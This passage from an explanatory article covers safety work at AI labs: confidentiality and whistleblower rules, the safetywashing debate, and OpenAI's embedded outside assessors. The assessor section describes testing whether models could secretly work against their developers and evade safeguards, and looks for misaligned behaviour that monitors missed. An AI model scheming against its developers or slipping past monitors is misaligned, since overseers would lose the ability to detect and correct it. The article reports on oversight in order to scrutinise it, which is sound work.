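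OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, and that it is improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Robinson's account is valuable because he saw the evidence for a dozen launches and was not especially worried about human extinction. However, his essay describes the company's culture, and the published extracts don't identify a launch that went ahead over an engineer's objection. He had also hired a public relations firm before the essay appeared. Achiam, who had worked with him, called the criticism substantial and correct, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

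### What contracts allow staff to reveal

Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements included clauses that required employees to keep silent and let the company revoke equity it had already granted. Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses so that staff could raise concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

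Anthropic promised in the 2025 versions of its scaling policy not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, so an engineer may be free to call a launch reckless but not to publish the test result that convinced them.

A California law in force since January 2026 protects some of these disclosures. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who takes a document to a journalist or an outside assessor. Applicants should read the confidentiality and equity terms before signing, and ask a lawyer about anything unclear.

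### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers changed Claude Opus 4 before its release after discovering that a dataset was missing from its training. More recently, Anthropic delayed its next model until January 2027, as Mathur reported, though companies delay models for many reasons.

Engineers at Anthropic also have reasons to doubt their influence. In February 2026 the company weakened its pledge to pause dangerous development, and that September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff take safety more seriously than people at other laboratories, but that many still expect to muddle through because they run things better than their competitors. These are impressions from conversations, but he talks to many employees of the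 companies and has criticised all the companies.

Much of the evidence about Google DeepMind comes from Shah's interview with Wiblin. Shah described launch tests that can stop a model, but also the difficulty of getting other safety changes into Gemini. Google's record of publishing safety documentation has been uneven. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety documentation. The engineers may well have finished their tests on time, but nobody outside Google could check before people were using the model.

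### Do safety jobs make dangerous work look responsible?

Some critics object to the jobs themselves. They argue that companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control, and that a respected safety team helps them recruit staff, reassure customers and keep regulators away. They call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, and argue that the reassurance is more convincing when the engineers are honest and skilled.

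Former insiders have made parts of this argument. Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Robinson said in an interview that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, hiring more engineers can't make the next model safe on schedule. Brundage regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he now thinks gave "license to sloppiness". He was talking about an idea, not a job, but he shares the worry that people who care about safety can provide the excuse for a careless launch.

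Robinson led the writing of GPT-6 Astra's system card, which Mowshowitz read as a warning that things were horribly wrong. OpenAI released the model anyway, with a careful report on its dangers.

People who defend these jobs reply that company safety teams have the most effect on how models are built. They can change the training data, the reward and the monitoring, and they see faults months before anyone outside does. An independent researcher could not have restored the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4. The outside report on the Hugging Face attack also depended on employees such as Korbak, who could explain OpenAI's systems to the investigators. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defends iterative deployment, arguing that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry found out by releasing them step by step.

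Leike seems to have agreed that working inside a company is valuable, since he went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Achiam, by contrast, said when he left in July 2026 that he could pursue the mission of AI safety from outside a frontier laboratory, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

Critics point to disbanded teams, shorter release cycles, dismissals and incidents that happened despite the safety staff. Defenders point to faults that engineers fixed and to the release that OpenAI shelved. These facts are compatible, but the two sides disagree about what would happen if the safety staff left, which no company has tested. Critics expect that a company without them would lose public trust and slow down, while defenders expect that it would launch the same models with worse safeguards.

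The defenders have better evidence on how models behave, and the critics on how fast companies build them. An engineer who wants a chatbot to stop giving dangerous diet advice can reasonably expect to make a difference from inside a company, but one who thinks the pace of development is itself the danger has much less reason to expect that a safety job will slow it.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

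Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of some models before release. In September 2026 Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI then published for this work, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

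| Assessor | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
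| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after training | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal computations to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors can see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed.

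Assessors have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

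Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often also approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions it lists are real. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, because its work resembles a contractor's. But the company reportedly turned down a possible OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values working separately.

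Under its publication rules, Apollo can't publish an engineer's concern on the engineer's word alone. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim formally, which the company calls an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The terms quoted by thezvi don't let OpenAI demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence that readers would need to check the finding.

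None of the four assessors decides whether a model ships or is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Transluce and OpenAI plan to come closer to such a check in a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, which could give outsiders their first good look at what happens to an engineer's findings.

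The assessments will probably require engineers to write more documentation, since outsiders now have to understand how a grader works and which conditions a test leaves out. If METR finds a failure that the monitors missed, someone at OpenAI will have to reproduce it, write an evaluation and try to fix it before the report appears. Engineers will also spend time explaining their work to people who may publish criticism of it. After Korbak's dismissal over his contact with METR, engineers would be wise to get written confirmation of what they may share.
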